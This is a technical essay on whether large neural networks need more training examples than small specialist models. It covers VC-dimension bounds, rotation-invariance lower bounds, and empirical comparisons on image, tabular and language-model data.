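The circles also provide a numerical test of the crossing formula. With 20 inputs, logistic regression has d = 21 and the 64–32 network has 3,457 weights. The specialist's approximation error cannot exceed 50%, because the two labels are equally common and always giving the same answer is wrong half the time. Even with ε = 50%, if we use the network's weight count for D, the network stays behind under the formula until about 11,800 examples. In the experiment, it was already 49 points ahead with 2,040 examples for fitting.

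The specialist does better in a broader comparison. The next table shows how often the linear model beat the 256–128–64 network in the paper's results. The linear model is logistic regression for classification tasks and ridge regression for tasks with numerical targets.

| Examples in the dataset | Datasets | Linear model ahead | Network ahead | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
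| 500 to 5,000 | 21 | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| Over 5,000 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The theorem may well be right about which model does better on small datasets. The linear model won on all of them. Its lead was wide on a simulated materials problem with 400 examples and 100 inputs, where ridge regression explained 99.8% of the variance and the network 80.9%, but on three of the others the lead was three examples or fewer. Each row also contains different problems, so the small datasets may be the more linear ones. The networks had no dropout, batch normalisation or tuning to the dataset. Even so, they usually beat the linear model once the datasets had a few thousand examples, far fewer than 913,000.

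The combined method is a poor example of a small specialist. Its library includes two neural networks and several kinds of boosted trees, and Aledhari and colleagues report that tree-based models dominate the weights on most datasets. Its lead also grows with n, whereas a lead due to low capacity should be greatest on small datasets. The paper gives two sets of figures for how often the method came first on small, medium and large datasets, and both rise with size. One is 57%, 67% and 89%, and the other is 29%, 38% and 56%. The accuracy tables fit the lower set. Aledhari and colleagues attribute the rise to better estimates of the weights. On iris, where those estimates are noisy, the combination classified one fewer flower correctly than logistic regression.

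### Three meanings of "needs more examples"

The claim that a large network needs more examples than a small specialist can be about the number needed for a guarantee, the number needed under the worst-case data distribution, or the number needed for the problem at hand. The same network can need 500 times more data than the specialist in one of these senses and no more in another.

A guarantee requires enough examples for a theorem to ensure a given error on every source. If both bounds have the same form and constants, D/d is the right ratio for comparing how many examples the two models need. Someone who must certify a model before seeing any test data, and has no other theorem to rely on, needs D/d times as many examples for the network. But the number required depends on the proof as well as the network, so a better proof can lower it without changing any of the network's predictions.

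Lower bounds limit how well any method can do on the worst source. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, consider a class that can shatter a set twice as large as the training sample. They show that for any learning method, there is a source that some rule in the class labels perfectly, but on which the method has an error of at least 12.5% with probability at least 1/7. If the 64–32 network had a VC dimension of 2,500, this result would apply to every method trained on 1,250 examples or fewer. An exercise in the book gives a lower bound on the average error for the worst source of (D − n)/(2D), where D is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples. For 104 examples, this is about 48%. These bounds need not describe the error on the iris data, which may not resemble the worst source.

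The evidence for a particular problem is a learning curve, which plots test error against the number of training examples, n, from one fixed source. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) points out that the worst-case theory describes only the upper envelope of all such curves. Observing that envelope would require measuring curves for many sources and keeping only the worst error at each n. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) explains that the envelope can fall much more slowly than any individual curve because the source used in a worst-case lower bound can change with the sample size, whereas a real problem stays the same as data accumulate. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) also describes the worst-case framework as too pessimistic to explain performance in practice, because real data are rarely worst-case.

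Bousquet and colleagues showed that if the source is fixed and some rule in the class fits it perfectly, the error for any nontrivial class can fall at one of only three rates, which are exponential, proportional to 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. A finite class of M rules has the exponential rate. If p is the smallest nonzero test error among those rules, the chance that any imperfect rule fits all n examples is at most M(1 − p)ⁿ, which falls exponentially with n.

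Logistic regression and the 64–32 network are both finite classes when their parameters are stored as 32-bit numbers. If each class contains a perfect rule for the source, and training finds a rule that fits the data, both errors eventually fall exponentially, however different their VC dimensions. But the single-output network has up to 2^77,856 rules, so this argument gives no useful bound until n exceeds roughly 54,000/p, which may be very large because p may be tiny. The theory describes the long-run shape of the error curve but does not supply a sample size.

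To find how many examples a model needs, one has to measure its learning curve. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) did this for 28 learning methods on 265 tabular datasets, starting at 16 examples and increasing the training set by about 9% at a time, with 25 different splits of the data. When a curve is used to estimate how much data a task needs, even the input scaling must be based on the training set alone, because a practitioner would not yet have the rest of the data.

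The learning curves of different methods often cross, as the VC comparison suggests, but many are less regular than √(D/n). About 28% of the curves for neural networks and 5% of those for logistic regression were significantly ill-behaved. In some, error rose as the training set grew, and in others it fell slowly at first and then faster. Error can fall to a target level, rise above it and fall back again, so even on one problem there may be no single number of examples that a method needs.

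### Why a larger bound does not prove a larger error

If one method's error is at most 22% and another's is at most 490%, either may have the smaller error. Comparing the bounds predicts the ranking only if both overestimate the error by a similar factor.

Textbooks have encouraged that assumption. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) quotes advice from Abu-Mostafa and colleagues that practitioners can use the VC bound as a guideline "relatively if not absolutely". On iris, the bound fails as a relative guide too. If we use weight counts as the VC dimensions of the networks, √(D/n) is about 5 times the test error for logistic regression, 13 times for the 64–32 network and 300 times for the 256–128–64 network. The problem is not limited to small datasets. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) notes that test error can fall as a network gains hidden units, even though every capacity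 measure based on the number of weights rises.

To prove that the network does worse than the specialist, we would need a lower bound on the network's error that exceeds the upper bound on the specialist's error for the same source. The general VC lower bound does not provide this, because the source it uses is also hard for the specialist. Suppose the source assigns random labels to 2,500 points in four dimensions. Linear rules can label these points in at most about 5·10¹⁵ ways, and each labelling has a probability of at most e^(−50) of matching the random labels on at least 60% of the points. The best linear rule therefore mislabels more than 40% of the points, except with a probability of about one in a million, so logistic regression has no real advantage on such data.

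Even on a problem that suits the specialist, the VC dimension does not determine whether a large network needs more data, because that depends on how the network is trained. A ReLU network can reproduce any linear classifier, since a pair of units can pass a number through unchanged, one handling positive values and the other negative. A training method that searched the whole network class but chose linear rules whenever they fitted well could therefore need hardly more examples than logistic regression, although the VC dimension of the class would be unchanged.

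## Problems on which a general network provably needs more examples

A large network can reproduce a specialist model's rules, so its hypothesis class alone does not determine whether it needs more data. A proof that it does must show that a particular training method fails on a particular problem below a certain number of examples.

In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved such a result for networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the training loss. They compared fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer, with convolutional networks, which apply the same few weights at every position of the input.

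### Comparing two sums of squares

Each example has p inputs, drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution and split into two equal halves. The label indicates which half has the larger sum of squares.

The convolutional network in the proof squares each coordinate of the input, averages the squares over each half, and compares a weighted sum of the two averages with a threshold. The final step uses only two numbers however large p is, so the rule is a line in the plane and the class has VC dimension 3. One of these lines labels every input correctly. The number of examples needed for a given error and confidence therefore does not depend on p.

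Li and colleagues prove that a fully connected network needs on the order of p² examples to get below a certain fixed error rate, however wide or deep it is. The result holds even if its units can also square their inputs.

The comparison also included colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, labelled by whether the first colour channel has a larger sum of squares than the second. The convolutional networks had 10 channels per hidden layer, and the fully connected networks had thousands of units per layer. The convolutional networks consistently did better, both on images of Gaussian noise and on photographs from CIFAR-10, which the theorem does not cover.

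### Why gradient descent treats rotated inputs alike

A rotation R replaces each input vector x by Rx. This mixes the p numbers in x but preserves all distances between examples. Suppose we rotate every training and test input in the same way and keep the labels. A fully connected network then makes the same predictions as before, apart from differences caused by its random starting weights, for three reasons.

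1. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix W. If training on the rotated data starts from WR⁻¹ instead, the product is WR⁻¹Rx = Wx, so the later layers receive the same numbers as in the original run.
2. Both networks make the same errors, so gradient descent changes their later layers identically. It changes the first layer of the rotated network by the original change times R⁻¹. The two first layers therefore still differ only by the factor R⁻¹ after this step, and after every later one.
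3. Independent Gaussian starting weights have no preferred direction, so WR⁻¹ is just as likely a starting point as W.

A training method with this property is called rotation-invariant. It remains rotation-invariant with momentum, any schedule of step sizes, and an L2 penalty, which discourages a large sum of squared weights.

Li and colleagues use a simpler task to illustrate why a rotation-invariant method needs more examples. Each input has p entries, only one of which is nonzero. That entry is either +1 or −1, and the label is its sign. The method's predictions can depend only on the inputs' lengths and the angles between them. If no training example has its nonzero entry at position i, the test inputs with +1 and −1 at that position are both at right angles to every training example. The method cannot distinguish them, although their labels are opposite, so it is wrong half the time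 on such inputs. With fewer than p/2 examples, at least half the positions are missing from the training set, and the expected error is at least 25%. A model that gives every position the same weight can learn the task from one example.

### From one target to all its rotations

If a rotation-invariant method learns the sum-of-squares target on every input distribution, it must also learn every rotated version of that target. This is because rotating the inputs can turn a rotated target back into the original, which changes the input distribution but not the method's error. The method therefore needs at least as many examples as the VC lower bound requires for the whole family of rotated targets.

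To see how large this family is, let m = p/2, and call the two halves of the input x and z. Because a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), rotating each pair (xᵢ, zᵢ) by 45 degrees turns the difference of squares into a sum of products. Rotating one of the halves as well gives the rule

label = sign of the sum of Uᵢⱼxᵢzⱼ over all i and j

where U can be any m-by-m rotation matrix. Take an input with a 1 at position i of the first half, a 1 at position j of the second half, and zeros elsewhere. Its label is the sign of Uᵢⱼ. If U is a very small rotation, we can choose the signs of all its entries above the diagonal freely, and the entries below the diagonal take the opposite signs. The family therefore shatters the m(m − 1)/2 inputs with i < j. Two colour channels of a 32-by-32 image have 2,048 inputs, which gives a VC dimension of at least 523,776, compared with 3 for the convolutional network.

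This argument allows the hard source to depend on the training method, so a source that is hard for one schedule of step sizes might be easy for another. To find a single task that is hard for every rotation-invariant method, Li and colleagues fixed the inputs as Gaussian. This distribution is unchanged by rotation, so the inputs alone don't reveal which rotated target is the right one. Each label supplies at most one bit, and the number of substantially different rotated targets is exponential in m(m − 1)/2, so identifying the right one takes on the order of m² labels. The theorem does not specify the constant or the error rate below which it applies.

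A version for numerical targets has explicit constants. The target is a weighted sum of the squared inputs, and the learner has to find the weights. For some choice of weights, a rotation-invariant method needs at least

(1 − ε)·p(p + 3)/2 − 1

examples to bring its squared error down to a fraction ε of the error from always predicting zero. A convolutional network needs at most p. For 100 inputs and ε = 10%, the fully connected network needs at least 4,634 examples and the convolutional one at most 100.

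The lower bound in these proofs depends on the capacity of the set of rotated targets, which the training method cannot tell apart without labels, and not on the network's own VC dimension. The bound is therefore the same for two of the fully connected networks in Li and colleagues' experiments, which had about 9 million and about 131 million weights. If the label depended only on the input's distance from the origin, rotating the target would not change it, so the set would have only one member and the argument would give no useful lower bound for either network.

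### Targets that depend on few inputs

In an earlier paper, *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) studied problems with many irrelevant inputs, where the label depends only on whether one of the p inputs exceeds a threshold. Ng proved that, for any rotation-invariant method, there is a problem of this kind on which the method needs on the order of p/ε examples to reach an error of ε.

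The proof starts from the class of all linear classifiers, which has VC dimension p + 1. The VC lower bound implies that some source and linear target require on the order of p/ε examples. We then rotate the inputs until the target's boundary is perpendicular to the first axis. The target now depends only on the first input, and the method's error does not change.

Ng's list of rotation-invariant methods includes neural networks and logistic regression with no penalty or an L2 penalty, so the lower bound applies to both the large network and the usual small specialist. It does not apply to logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which limits the sum of the absolute weights and tends to set most of them to zero. The number of examples needed with this penalty grows only with the logarithm of p. The L1 and L2 versions use the same class of linear rules, so the VC dimension of that class cannot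 explain the difference.

In Ng's simulations with 100 examples and one relevant input, the L1 version still had a low error with 1,000 inputs. The error of the L2 version quickly approached 50% as the number of irrelevant inputs grew.

When the targets are numbers without noise, p examples are usually enough to determine a linear rule exactly, so the disadvantage might seem to end there. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, showed that it persists when the targets are noisy. In their problem, the target is one of the p inputs plus noise of variance σ², and there are c training examples per input. Beyond the unavoidable noise, any rotation-invariant method has an expected squared error of at least

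((p − 1)/p)·σ²/(σ² + c)

Replacing each weight in the linear model with a product of two parameters, wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, and training these by gradient descent reduces this error to the order of σ²·log p/(cp). The model can still represent exactly the same linear functions. The step for uᵢ is proportional to vᵢ, and the step for vᵢ to uᵢ, so weights near zero move slowly and speed up as they grow. If all weights start near zero, the relevant one reaches its correct value while the others are still small. Training has to stop at about that point, because the irrelevant weights eventually fit the noise.

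*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar gap for logistic regression. If only s of the p inputs matter, any rotation-invariant method has an excess logistic loss of at least order (p − 1)/n after n examples, while the product version achieves order s·log p/n. With 5 relevant inputs out of 1,000, the first formula is 29 times the second, leaving out constants. The gap comes from random labels. If the training data gave the true probability of each label instead, slightly more than p examples would determine the weights exactly, and a rotation-invariant method could find them.

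### Patterns that move and sequences that point

In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (2024), Lahoti, Karp and colleagues object that comparing two sums of squares is not much like recognising a cat, which can appear anywhere in a picture. In their task, an image consists of k patches of r numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, and the label indicates which. Gaussian noise covers the whole image.

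They compare three networks with one hidden unit per patch. In the locally connected network, each unit receives only its own patch and has its own weights, whereas the convolutional network uses the same weights for every patch. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and a factor for the noise variance that all three requirements share. The last column is for 64 patches of 48 numbers, the size of a 32-by-32 colour image.

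| Network | Weights | Examples needed | With k = 64, r = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | r | at most k + r | 112 |
| Locally connected | kr | at least kr | 3,072 |
| Fully connected | k²r | at least k²r | 196,608 |

The convolutional network learns the pattern once, from all patches together. The locally connected network has to learn it separately for each patch, which multiplies the number of examples needed by k. The fully connected network also has to learn which inputs form a patch, which multiplies the number by k again. Here the number of examples needed does grow roughly in line with the number of weights, because each architecture has one unit per patch.

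A more elaborate architecture can also need less data than a simple one. Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, study sequences of N items, each containing p numbers. The answer depends on q of these items, and each sequence specifies which ones. They prove that feedforward networks of any size need at least on the order of N·p examples. A transformer can use attention to retrieve the specified items, so the number of examples it needs hardly depends on N. But a single-layer transformer needs at least q attention heads (units that each look up items independently). With fewer heads, it cannot learn the general version of the task, where each position has its own list of relevant items, however much data it has.

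### Rotating real tables

In a table of patients or houses, each column has its own meaning, such as age or price, and a rotation mixes the columns. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, used this to test whether rotation invariance matters in practice. They took 15 classification datasets with 5 to 54 numerical columns and trained on at most 10,000 rows of each. They rescaled every column to a Gaussian shape, then applied the same random rotation to the training and test inputs.

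The comparison included decision-tree methods, which split the data on one column at a time, and two kinds of network. One was a ResNet, here a fully connected network with shortcuts between layers. The other was the FT-Transformer, which is not rotation-invariant because it first converts each column into its own vector. The benchmark tested about 400 random settings per method on each dataset.

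The trees were the most accurate on the original data, followed by the FT-Transformer and then the ResNet. Rotating the data reversed this order, because it left the ResNet's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered that of the other methods.

Rotation destroys no information, and the number of examples stayed the same, so the trees' lead must have depended on the original columns. Irrelevant columns seem to be part of the reason, as Ng's theorem suggests. When Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the less important half of the columns before rotating, the rotation did less damage. *TabPFN* (2022), which introduces a pretrained transformer for small tables, reports a similar test. Boosted trees were highly sensitive to rotation. The transformer was less sensitive but still did better on the original columns.

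These experiments do not show how many extra examples a network would need to catch up, because they do not vary training set size. Rotation invariance also probably does not fully explain the trees' lead. When Grinsztajn and colleagues slightly smoothed the training labels, the trees became markedly less accurate, while the networks' accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the trees were also better at fitting irregular patterns.

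### How the gap can disappear

The single-task theorems for rotation-invariant methods mostly assume inputs with no preferred direction, which is rarely true of real data. Warmuth and colleagues give an example in which the relevant input varies twice as much as the others. A rotation-invariant method can then find that input by looking for the direction of greatest variance, so the lower bound does not hold on such data.

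Ordinary gradient descent may not exploit this kind of structure, however. Warmuth and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. A standard fully connected network and one with product weights in its first layer both reached 85% accuracy. After the researchers doubled the number of inputs by adding random-noise pixels, the network with product weights still reached 85%, but the standard one reached only 71%.

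Changing the optimiser can also break the symmetry. Adam and AdaGrad adjust the step size separately for each weight, so they are not rotation-invariant and escape the p² bound. But with the usual random start, they still treat any reordering of the inputs alike. Li and colleagues use this to prove a smaller gap on the task of telling whether two white pixels in a row of p pixels are adjacent or have one pixel between them. Any method that ignores the order of the pixels needs at least p/10 examples to reduce its expected error to 25%. For 1,000 pixels, this is 100 examples, while a convolutional network needs about nine to label every row correctly with 99% confidence.

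Breaking the symmetry does not always help. In the sparse linear problems that Warmuth and colleagues analysed, Adam and AdaGrad moved away from the sparse solution and fitted the noise before the signal.

The proof also depends on the starting weights. It does not apply to a fully connected network that starts with the weight pattern of a convolutional one, because those weights already favour some directions over others, even though the architecture and its VC dimension are unchanged. For the same reason, it does not apply to a network pretrained on other data.

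## Large and small models trained on the same data

The theorems about rotation-invariant training apply to tasks that researchers designed. Researchers test whether large models need more data on ordinary problems by training models of different sizes on the same examples, from random starting weights, and comparing their test errors. If capacity determines how much data a model needs, the smaller models should have lower test error when examples are scarce, although this can also happen because the larger model was trained badly.

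### Training error as a diagnosis

The uniform-convergence bound on estimation error assumes that the learner finds the rule with the lowest training error in its class. Gradient descent may return one with a higher training error. The difference is the optimisation error, which has to be added to the bound.

A wide network can reproduce a narrower one of the same design if the weights of its extra units are zero, so its lowest possible training error is no higher than the narrower network's. If the wide network ends with a higher training error, optimisation has failed. If it ends with a lower training error but a higher test error, it has overfitted, and the extra error is estimation error.

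The comparison is valid only if both networks use the same training settings. Early stopping and penalties on large weights raise training error by design, so a higher training error in a regularised network is not necessarily a failure.

### Widening image networks

In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) trained networks on random subsets of four image datasets, the largest of which was ImageNet. The subsets ranged from a few images per class to the full dataset. For each architecture and subset size, they tried several learning rates and chose the one that performed best on a held-out tenth of the subset. Networks trained on small subsets received as many updates as those trained on the full data, so under-training is unlikely to explain the results.

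On ImageNet, widening ResNet-101 to 16 times its usual number of weights, or roughly 700 million, did no harm even with about 2.3 pictures per class. This is weak evidence, because every network probably predicts badly with so few pictures of 1,000 classes. The best width hardly depended on the amount of data, which is more informative. ResNet-101 needed about 384 channels in its first block to come close to its best performance, whether it had 10,000 pictures or 1.2 million. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a fully connected network needed 1,024 to 2,048 units per layer at every training set size, whereas VC reasoning would imply using a narrower network for the smaller sets.

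A large network can seem to overfit on one measure but not on another. Bornschein and colleagues mostly report cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. When ResNet-101 memorised a small subset, its test loss rose steeply but its error rate stayed about the same, because it had become overconfident without changing many of its answers. Dividing its output scores by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities removed the rise. The researchers chose the temperature using the held-out tenth.

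The experiments also included a small specialist, logistic regression, which has 7,850 weights on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Bornschein and colleagues compared it with a fully connected network that has three layers of 2,048 units and about 10 million weights. To cover the whole learning curve, they estimated each model's total loss from predicting every new digit after training on all the earlier ones. Over 60,000 digits, the network's total was lower by 11,982, or about 0.2 per digit. The total includes predictions after only a handful of examples, where VC reasoning favours logistic regression most, so any early advantage it had was small compared with the network's later advantage.

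Bornschein and colleagues found no pair of large networks whose learning curves clearly crossed. They conjecture that if one well-tuned network outperforms another at one training set size, it does so at every size. The conjecture covers only networks so large that doubling them brings no visible gain. It excludes logistic regression because of that model's approximation error.

### Small image networks that beat ResNet-20

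Brigato and Iocchi (2020), in *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data*, conclude that small networks can beat large ones when there are few training pictures. They trained three plain convolutional networks of different widths and the deeper ResNet-20 on subsets of CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs. The "augmented" columns give results for training with randomly shifted and mirrored copies.

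| Pictures per class | Narrow plain network, 27,000 weights | Wide plain network, 398,000 weights | ResNet-20, 273,000 weights | Wide plain network, augmented | ResNet-20, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.7 | 31.9 | 23.3 | 32.5 | 26.6 |
| 40 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 31.9 | 45.5 | 38.5 |
| 160 | 49.4 | 53.9 | 44.7 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| 320 | 53.9 | 59.5 | 51.3 | 67.7 | 71.0 |
| 1,280 | 62.3 | 69.8 | 71.5 | 77.2 | 84.8 |

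With ten pictures per class, even the narrow network was six points more accurate than ResNet-20. The number of weights does not explain this, because the wide plain network has more weights than ResNet-20 and was more accurate than both ResNet-20 and the narrow network. Brigato and Iocchi count ResNet-20 as the most complex because it does about twice as much arithmetic per picture. Among the three plain networks, which differ only in width, the widest was the most accurate at every training set size on CIFAR-10. But on photographs of house numbers, the narrowest led by about two points with 20 pictures per class.

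The training methods also differed. The plain networks used Adam and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. ResNet-20 used ordinary gradient descent with momentum and no dropout. Even without dropout, the wide plain network led by seven points at ten pictures per class, so dropout was not decisive. The choice of optimiser may have mattered more.

The paper's results tables give no training errors, so they do not show directly whether ResNet-20 overfitted, but the effect of augmentation suggests that it did. At 160 pictures per class, augmentation raised ResNet-20's accuracy by 16 points and the wide plain network's by 6, letting ResNet-20 catch up. Without augmentation, ResNet-20 took the lead only at 1,280 pictures per class.

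These crossing curves show that someone who compares two ordinary networks on a small sample may pick the one that does worse on a large sample. They do not refute the conjecture of Bornschein and colleagues, because the plain networks were still improving as they grew wider.

### Networks with millions of weights per picture

In *Large Neural Networks Learning from Scratch with Very Few Data*, Linse and Martinetz (2022) trained three standard image networks without the usual protections against overfitting (augmentation, dropout and weight decay). Every network reached zero training error. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The last column gives earlier results from support vector machines, classifiers with far fewer parameters, using hand-designed image features.

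| Task | Training pictures per class | ResNet-18, 11 million weights | ResNet-101, 43 million | VGG19, 140 million | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kinds of bird | 30 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 aircraft models | 67 | 49.9 | 58.9 | 68.8 | 48.7 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 10 | 37.2 | 40.5 | 37.0 | 43.0 |
| 196 car models | about 42 | 20.3 | 24.3 | 16.1 | 69.5 |

VGG19 scored 19 points higher than ResNet-18 on aircraft but 4 points lower on cars. It also did not beat it on flowers, although Linse and Martinetz write that the two larger networks consistently beat ResNet-18, the smallest. The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the networks differ in design and most of VGG19's weights are in its last three layers. It does show that a network can learn despite a huge surplus of weights. With 20 pictures each of aeroplanes and motorbikes, VGG19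 reached about 95% accuracy, although it had 3.5 million weights per picture.

On cars, the specialist, a support vector machine, clearly beat ResNet-101. ResNet-101 labelled every training picture correctly but three quarters of the test pictures wrongly, so its optimisation had not failed. Going from 20 to about 42 training pictures per class raised its accuracy from 6.8% to 24.3%, still 45 points below the support vector machine. A small hypothesis class saves data only if its few rules suit the problem. On birds, a support vector machine with different hand-designed features reached only 5%.

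### Deep networks and random forests on small tables

In *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018) compared deep networks with random forests on 116 datasets from the UCI repository. The median dataset had 601 examples. Every network had ten hidden layers of 100 units, which came to 155 weights per training example on average. They trained every network for 200 passes over the training data with the same settings, without tuning.

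The random forest was more accurate than the network on 72 of the 116 datasets, and by an average of 2.4 percentage points over the whole collection. Dropout reduced the gap to 1.5 points. The network's disadvantage is much smaller than one would expect from its ratio of weights to examples. On one dataset, the network scored 90.3% and the forest 62.9%, which is below the 65.0% achieved by always predicting the more common label.

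Low capacity doesn't explain the forest's lead either. The forest averages 500 trees, and Olson and colleagues say each tree is usually grown until it fits its training data perfectly. Averaging cancels many of the individual trees' mistakes.

They suggest that a deep network does something similar internally. In a simulation with 400 noisy training points, they split the last layer of a trained network into eight overlapping sub-networks, each of which fitted all 400 points. Test accuracy was 79% to 82% for the sub-networks and 85% for the whole network. The sub-networks made partly different mistakes, so adding their outputs removed some of the errors. The simulation shows that such a decomposition exists, but not that it explains why large networks predict well.

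Other comparisons are less favourable to networks. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), a paper on networks with a form of associative memory, describes standard networks as consistently outperformed on small UCI datasets by forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. It ranked 25 methods on 75 datasets of fewer than 1,000 examples. Ranks don't show the size of the differences, so a method can lose consistently but by small margins. *When are Deep Networks really better than Decision Forests* (Xu, 2021) found that, even on images and sound, forests did better with few examples and networks overtook them as the samples grew.

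### Language models with 200 million tokens

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave the correct token. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that this loss falls predictably as the model, its training data and the computing power grow. They also found that if the data stay fixed, making the model larger eventually raises the loss. Researchers later settled on about 20 training tokens per weight as the best ratio for a given amount of computing.

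In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train language models when text is scarce but computing power is plentiful. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights on 200 million tokens of web text. The largest model was 140 times the size recommended by the rule of 20 tokens per weight.

With the usual weight decay of 0.1, larger models brought little benefit. Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the data for each model size, but a tenfold increase in weights lowered the loss by less than 0.1. The model with 1.4 billion weights did slightly worse than the one with 600 million.

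Tuning the weight decay as well changed the result. The best setting was 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value. The loss then fell with every increase in size, and followed the curve

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of weights in billions. The best loss without this tuning was 3.75. A fall from 3.75 to 3.43 means that the model assigns the correct token a probability about 38% higher, as a geometric average.

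Weight decay shrinks every weight towards zero at each update, by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. Over eight passes through the data, a weight in the largest model that received no other updates would lose about a quarter of its size at a setting of 0.1, and almost all of it at 3.2. At the higher setting, a weight stays large only if the training text keeps producing updates that restore it. Patterns that recur throughout the text produce more of these updates than chance features of a single passage.

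Kim and colleagues used training loss to check that the untuned models had overfitted. When each model made its best number of passes through the data, which was eight for the two smaller models and four for the two larger ones, training loss varied erratically with size. When all four models made four passes, training loss fell steadily as size increased, while test loss still rose. For a single model, more passes also lowered training loss and raised test loss.

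Overfitting may not fully explain the reversal between the two largest models. The model with 1.4 billion weights had only 16 layers, while the one with 600 million had 24. The larger model also stayed slightly behind with 1.6 billion training tokens, where overfitting should matter less. Their results were within about 0.02 of each other at every amount of data.

Overconfidence does not fully explain these results either. It can raise test loss without changing many predictions, as in the ImageNet experiments, but weight decay also affected accuracy here. On three question-answering benchmarks, larger models gained little accuracy under the usual settings but improved steadily once Kim and colleagues tuned the weight decay.

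### One pass, many passes and stronger weight decay

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using 100 million tokens and models whose depth and width grow together. They also trained masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens at random positions instead of predicting the next one. The table gives test loss, where "weak" means a weight decay of 0.1 and "strong" means between 0.8 and 1.6.

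| Training | 140 million weights | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token, one pass | 4.96 | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Next token, many passes, weak decay | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Next token, many passes, strong decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Masked diffusion, weak decay | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Masked diffusion, strong decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

After one pass over 100 million tokens, larger models tended to do worse, and one with 1.4 billion weights had a loss of 5.30. Failed optimisation is a better explanation than excess capacity, because one pass allows only about 380 updates and gives the models no repeated text to memorise. A shortage of data doesn't explain the result either, since further passes over the same tokens lowered that model's loss to 3.34.

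The diffusion models give the cleanest evidence on weight decay, because Xu and colleagues changed only that setting between the two rows. With stronger decay, the largest of the three models went from worst to best. Under weak decay, it overfitted soonest. Its test loss was lowest after 141 passes, compared with 483 for the middle model and 789 for the smallest.

Larger next-token models did better even under weak decay, unlike the two largest models of Kim and colleagues. Moving from weak to strong decay improved results by about 0.45 at each size, but this overstates the effect of decay alone, because Xu and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for strong decay.

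They then trained next-token models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens and found that scarce data cost the larger models more. The standard formula for language-model loss cannot describe this. It adds one term for the number of weights, N, and another for the number of distinct tokens, U:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/U^β

The first of these terms is roughly an approximation error and the second an estimation error. Because U appears only in the second, adding data should lower the loss equally at every model size. Xu and colleagues instead used

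loss = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

in which the larger of the two terms in brackets dominates. Extra data hardly helps a small model, whose limit is its size, but it helps a large model a good deal. The typical error of the fit was 0.008, compared with 0.027 for the standard formula.

A large model can thus gain more than a small one from extra data, yet already be better without it. In the fitted formula, the larger model has the lower loss at every amount of data, whereas VC bounds predict that it is worse until there is enough data.

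Xu and colleagues improved the results further by also training each model on copies of the text with random tokens hidden. The gain over strong weight decay alone rose from 0.006 for a model with 72 million weights to about 0.03 for the two largest, which fits the view that larger models have more overfitting to prevent. They estimate that hiding tokens helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. The effect on benchmarks was less clear. The largest gain was on a set of yes-or-no questions, where the model's score rose from 45% to 55%, but random guessing would score 50%.

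### Averaging several models

Kim and colleagues also averaged the outputs of models trained separately on the same 200 million tokens. Averaging three models with 300 million weights each gave a lower loss than the 3.43 that their curve predicts for a single model of unlimited size. Large ensembles worked best when each member was trained with twice as many passes over the data and half as much weight decay as was best for a single model. Each member overfitted more, but averaging partly offset this.

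The paper's main estimate is that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well. This figure reflects the combined effect of weight decay and averaging, which the table shows separately. It is the predicted limit for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, so it depends on extrapolating several fitted curves.

| Method | Data the usual recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|
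| Tuned weight decay, one model with 1.4 billion weights | 2.09 times as much |
| Tuned weight decay, predicted limit for one model | 2.29 times |
| Five models with 1.4 billion weights each, averaged | 3.75 times |
| Predicted limit for size and number of models | 5.17 times |

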